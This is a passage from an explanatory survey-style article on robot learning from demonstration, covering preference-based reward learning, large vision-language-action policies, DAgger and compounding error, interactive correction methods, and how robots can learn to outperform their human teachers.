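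Learning from human preferences departs further from the survey, because the data need not include any demonstrations. The robot makes several attempts, a person rates or compares them, and an algorithm fits a reward function to the answers. A common model of comparisons is

P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

If gentle placement has a reward of 2 and throwing has 0, the model predicts that people will prefer the placement 88% of the time. Training adjusts R until such predictions match the recorded answers. The person only has to recognise a good result, so she can teach a robot something she couldn't do herself, and she can judge attempts that no teacher would demonstrate. Olsthoorn (2017), who works with expert ratings of robot trajectories in *Segmented active reward learning*, points out that existing versions learn from complete trajectories, so a low rating doesn't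 show which part of an attempt went wrong. R also remains partly ambiguous, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves the comparisons unchanged.

### Large robot policies in 2026

The mapping function is the approach that has grown most visibly. Its current form is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes the move from RT-1, which scaled up imitation learning, to RT-2, which added pretraining on images and text from the web.

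*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) is close to a pure example of learning a direct mapping from observations to actions. The model learns to maximise the probability of the recorded actions given the observation and the instruction, without reinforcement learning or a separate planner. Its first training stage uses over 100,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. Another AI model labelled these recordings in about two weeks. The second stage uses about 10,000 hours of recordings, mostly from Xiaomi's own robots.

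The model uses a technique called flow matching to avoid hitting the vase. During training, the developers mix each recorded action with random noise, and the network learns the direction from the mixture to the action. In use, it starts from pure noise and takes five steps towards an action. Different starting points can lead to the left or the right of the vase, so the network doesn't have to produce a path down the middle.

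To measure the effect of scale, Xiaomi's researchers pretrained versions of the model on up to 20,000 hours of gripper recordings and tested them on four tasks, including packing a bag and tidying a sofa, in places the robot had not seen. The average success rate was 26% without the recordings, 53% with 2,500 hours and 75% with all 20,000. The last doubling added only six points, so more data still helps, but each further point requires much more of it. On RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, the final model scored 57.4%, compared with 46.6% for the previous best. It succeeded at 80.2% of single-skill tasks but only 32.1% of new combinations of skills, where an explicit plan might have helped.

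*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) mixes the routes much more. Its five-billion-parameter model also learns by supervised prediction of actions, but its data include failed attempts and runs by earlier models, some of which had trained with reinforcement learning. Pooling these data without labels would bring back the averaging problem, because the model would blend good and bad ways of doing a task. The developers therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When they run the model, they request quality 5, no mistakes and a fast pace.

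The single model matched specialist models trained with reinforcement learning to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes, and it folded more laundry and built more boxes per hour. Versions without the labels or without the earlier models' runs did worse. The single model also folded a shirt on a two-armed robot, although the training data contained no laundry folding on that robot. It did about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts at controlling the robot.

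Two other components of π0.7 resemble the survey's other routes. One is a network that generates pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the main model chooses movements to get there. The developers call this a world model, but it predicts the desired result of an instruction, whereas the survey's system model, T, predicts the result of a particular action. The other is a high-level policy that breaks the task into steps such as "open the fridge door", like a plan but without explicit pre- or post-conditions. People can teach it with spoken demonstrations, by talking the robot through a new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and training the policy on the sequence of instructions. Physical Intelligence, which developed π0.7, has also published work on combining vision-language-action models with online reinforcement learning, in which the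 robot learns from its own attempts as it makes them.

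## What if the demonstrations are too few or too poor?

The survey covers the limits of learning from demonstration as well as its methods, but the practical detail is in Argall's and Chernova's theses. Both theses deal with states that the teacher never demonstrated. Chernova's also covers conflicting or faulty examples, robots that can't do better than their teacher, the need to choose features by hand, and the difficulty of teaching several robots at once.

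### Robots that ask for help

Teachers can cover missing states by giving more demonstrations, but they have to know which ones to give. Chernova found that teachers often give redundant demonstrations because they don't know what the robot still needs to learn. Her algorithm, Confidence-Based Autonomy, therefore lets the robot choose some of the demonstrations.

Before each action, the robot measures the distance from its current observation to the nearest demonstrated one, and its classifier's confidence in the choice of action. It acts alone only if the distance is small enough and the confidence high enough. Otherwise it stops and asks the teacher, which the QRIO humanoid did by opening its arms and saying, "What should I do now?" The teacher picks an action, and the robot performs it and adds the new observation-action pair to the dataset.

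To set the confidence threshold, the algorithm tests the classifier on demonstrations it has set aside and averages the classifier's confidence in its wrong answers. If the classifier wrongly chose "close the gripper" three times, with confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the robot will need a confidence above 0.6 to close the gripper without asking.

A robot can still be confident and wrong, so the teacher can also correct an action after the robot has started it. The system pairs her correction with the state in which the robot chose the action, which means she doesn't have to recreate the situation.

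Chernova compared five ways of choosing demonstrations in a driving simulator. The car always travelled at 60 mph and had to change lanes to avoid slower traffic.

| How demonstrations were chosen | Demonstrations | Time in collision after training |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher guesses what is needed | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Robot asks, one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Robot asks, calculated thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
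| Teacher corrects mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Robot asks and teacher corrects | 703 | 0% |

Each test lasted 1,000 time steps, so 1.9% and 2.7% are only 19 and 27 steps, and the difference between them means little. The reduction in demonstrations is much larger. Corrections alone took fewer demonstrations than the full algorithm but led to more collisions during training (278 versus 188). On a physical robot, 156 extra demonstrations would probably be better than 90 extra crashes.

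The method only works if the robot can pause to ask a question and wait for the answer. Chernova notes that a robot football match can change significantly in three seconds, which is too little time for this.

### Correcting a Segway's runs

The controller on Argall's balancing robot, a Segway RMP, sets new speeds so often that a teacher couldn't correct each one individually. Putting the robot back into exactly the same state is also impractical or impossible. In *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback*, the teacher therefore gives feedback on a recorded run, so the robot doesn't have to repeat it.

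She does this with advice-operators, which are functions that turn a recorded observation-action pair into a corrected one. *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction* (Argall, Sauser and colleagues, 2010) gives "Increase speed" as an example. Suppose the robot drove too slowly, at 0.50 m/s, over a stretch with 40 recorded pairs. If the operator raises speed by a tenth, one piece of advice produces 40 new pairs with the same observations and a speed of 0.55 m/s. The policy averages the actions of nearby examples, so adding the new pairs to the dataset is enough to update the policy.

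Argall and colleagues first tested this in 2008, with the Segway driving to a target position. Advice improved success and accuracy, with results similar to or better than those from additional demonstrations. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2012) compared the two again in *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* and found that feedback improved the policy more than extra demonstrations did, with a smaller dataset. The two kinds of data also covered different areas of the state space. However, one author gave all the demonstrations and feedback, so the experiment doesn't show whether a novice could do the same.

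### How small mistakes grow

Chernova's and Argall's corrections both add examples from states the robot itself reached. Later theory explains why these examples are so valuable. If the gripper arrives a centimetre too far left, it may nudge the box and turn it. The teacher never nudged the box, so no demonstration shows how to grasp it at that angle. The robot is now more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from anything it has seen, a process called compounding error.

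Suppose a task has H steps, and each step on which the robot acts wrongly costs 1. In states that the teacher visits, the robot makes a mistake with probability ε. In the worst case, it is lost after its first mistake and gets every remaining step wrong. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the informal calculation. The first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1, so the expected cost is

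Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1), for t = 1, …, H

which is about εH²/2 when εH is small. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the sum is 4.9. About 90% of runs contain no mistake at all, and the rest go wrong, on average, halfway through. Ross and Bagnell's formal bound of 2010 is of order εH², or 10. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, the expected cost would be εH, or 0.1.

### DAgger

In 2011, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

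1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and the robot learns a first policy.
2. The robot runs this policy and records the states it reaches, including the bad ones. (In early rounds, the teacher may control some of the steps.)
3. The teacher labels each recorded state with the action she would have taken there. For the gripper that is too far to the left, the label is "move right".
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and the robot learns a new policy from the whole dataset.
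5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that performs best.

Chernova's corrective demonstrations already worked much like this in 2009, but without the mathematical guarantee. DAgger's bound is of order uεH, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. In the example, εH is 0.1. If the teacher can always recover within five steps, u is about 5 and the bound is about 0.5, instead of 10. But if the first mistake knocks the box off the table and nobody can recover, u can be as large as 100, which brings the bound back to 10.

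The guarantee also assumes that the teacher can label any state the robot reaches, that the robot goes through enough rounds, and that one policy can fit all the collected labels well. In the behavioural cloning bound, ε is the error rate in the teacher's states, but in the DAgger bound it is the error rate in the robot's own states, where 0.001 may be much harder to achieve. Step 2 also requires letting a half-trained policy control a real arm.

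More recent theory makes plain behavioural cloning look less bad. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the factor H², even if it can question the teacher during its own runs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that, under three often reasonable assumptions, the number of demonstrations needed for a given share of the maximum reward doesn't grow with the length of the task. The assumptions are that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, that the class of possible policies isn't too complex, and that the robot learns with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises a policy for giving the teacher's action a very low probability.

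This is because longer demonstrations also contain more examples. If the task grows from 100 steps to 200, each demonstration supplies twice as many pairs for learning the same policy, so ε can fall from 0.001 to 0.0005. The quadratic bound then gives 0.0005 × 200² = 20, which is a tenth of the task, the same fraction as 10 out of 100 steps. The bound is still correct for a fixed ε, but it is too pessimistic for predicting how many demonstrations a long task will need. However, a robot that strays from the demonstrated states can still learn to recover only from data collected in the states it reaches.

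### Corrections in 2026

In *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (2022), Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues use "interactive imitation learning" for methods in which a teacher stays involved while the robot learns. One advantage, they say, is that people who can't demonstrate a task well may still be able to teach it. But they warn that teachers are inconsistent, make mistakes and have to adapt as the robot's behaviour changes.

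*I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for correction. The operator holds a pair of motorised arms that move with the robot's own. As soon as she touches a grip, she controls the whole robot, and when she lets go, the policy continues from wherever she left the robot. The system adds only the moments under her control to the dataset. The researchers retrain the policy after every 25 runs, so the next corrections address the mistakes that remain.

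They compared four such rounds, 100 runs in all, with 100 additional demonstrations. Both conditions started from the same base dataset. Five of the eight tasks give an idea of the results:

| Task | Base policy | With 100 more demonstrations | With 100 corrected runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang up a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Prepare breakfast bowls | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Pack books into storage | 12% | 52% | 92% |
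| Make microwave popcorn | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Open a fridge and pick up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Average of all eight tasks | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

Each real-robot figure comes from 25 trials, so a difference of a few points means little, but corrections did better on every task. More data reduces the problem of missing states, and correction reduces it much further for the same number of runs. The researchers didn't measure the total human time this took. Operators spent 72% less time in control in the fourth round than in the first, but somebody still had to watch every run.

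Correcting the policy mattered more than updating it between rounds. In simulation, a single batch of 100 corrected runs gave 89.2% on a strawberry-picking task and 80.0% on the fridge task, compared with 92.8% and 90.0% for four rounds. The single-batch fridge result varied by about 15 points between repeats, so the fridge comparison is rather weak evidence for working in rounds.

### Conflicting and faulty examples

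Chernova gives three reasons why demonstrations conflict: several actions may be equally good, sensors are noisy, and people make mistakes. The robot can't tell these causes apart, because each one produces different actions for nearly the same state. A robot that asks for help when it is unsure will keep asking indefinitely, because every answer adds another conflicting example and its confidence stays low.

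Her option classes resolve this by letting the robot choose at random among the demonstrated actions, in proportion to how often they occur. But the method assumes all these actions are valid. If the teacher makes the same mistake often enough in a region where examples already conflict, the mistake becomes one of the robot's options.

Current policies can learn a whole distribution of actions, so variety in the demonstrations is no longer a problem. Song, Chandirasekar and colleagues (2026) collected it deliberately in *CrowdMAPS*. They recorded real robot runs and had 47 people, most of whom had never used a robot arm, look at key moments in a web browser and suggest other positions the gripper could move to next. A suggestion typically took 7 to 12 seconds and needed no robot.

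The average success rate across the real-world tasks rose from 38.7% with one action per key moment to 74.2% with ten. The gains were largest for long tasks and for tasks whose steps can be done in several orders, such as sorting two cubes. Using the same number of random variations on the recorded action achieved only 43.3%, so the human suggestions contained useful information.

Policies that output continuous movements scored an average of 73% when the ten-action data was added, compared with 53% when expert demonstrations that took about as much robot time were added. But the suggestions required about 1.5 times as much human time to match the demonstrations' performance, so they make sense when robot time is scarcer than human time.

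Suggesting alternative actions doesn't solve the problem of missing states. Nobody executes these actions, so the dataset contains no record of what happens after them, and a robot that chooses one may end up in an unfamiliar state. Song and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the alternative actions less weight in training and keeping only suggestions that fit a chosen strategy.

Someone still has to find the faulty examples. In CrowdMAPS, a researcher checked every suggestion, and between 51% and 98% passed, depending on the task. Adding the wrong kind of data can make a policy much worse. In I3L's strawberry task, a policy trained on everything in the collected runs, including the robot's own mistakes, succeeded 10.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% when it was trained only on the original demonstrations and the corrections.

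### Doing better than the teacher

A policy that copies its teacher also copies the teacher's errors, which Chernova lists as a limit of her own method. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2007) had found one way around this in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher*. Their simulated robot learned to intercept a ball by copying the nearest recorded example. The teacher then marked the parts of its attempts that went badly, and the algorithm took these marks into account when choosing what to copy. As in preference learning, the teacher only had to recognise a bad attempt. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009), in *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, report that the robot came to outperform its teacher in both success and efficiency.

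Reinforcement learning makes this more general, because it evaluates an action by its result. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a method called Recap for large robot policies. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with help from an expert, and receives a reward that depends on whether it succeeded. A second network learns from these attempts to predict progress towards success. Recap uses its predictions to estimate each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than what the policy would normally achieve from that state. If the robot normally has a 60% chance of getting the box onto the shelf from its current state, and a particular grip raises this to 80%, the grip's advantage is 0.2.

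Like π0.7 with its quality labels, the policy trains on both good and bad actions and then produces the kind marked as improvements. Reinforcement learning has therefore loosened the limit set by the teacher's skill more directly than extra demonstrations could. But it requires a way to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

### Chosen features and several robots

Chernova warns that a complex robot could have hundreds of possible features, and that a classifier might need many demonstrations to learn which ones to ignore. Her robots also chose from hand-coded actions, such as turning left. More data has done the most to reduce this limit. Vision-language-action models don't need anyone to list the relevant features, but they need thousands of hours of recordings instead.

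The last limit is the teacher's attention. Chernova taught up to seven Sony AIBO robot dogs at once to move between beacons, each with room for a limited number of robots. When all seven started together and learned separately, training took 298 demonstrations and 95 minutes. A robot waited an average of 12 seconds for the teacher to respond, and at one point requests came without a break for three and a half minutes. Introducing the robots one at a time cut the average wait to 4.5 seconds but made training about 12% longer.

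Sharing one policy helped far more. The seven robots then needed 44 demonstrations and 23 minutes in total, and the average wait fell to 1.2 seconds. Separate learning had taken about 43 demonstrations per robot, so teaching all seven together took hardly more demonstrations than teaching one, and nearly all the extra demonstrations had been repetition. A shared policy works only when every robot has the same job, although Chernova suggests that robots with different jobs could still share the parts they have in common.
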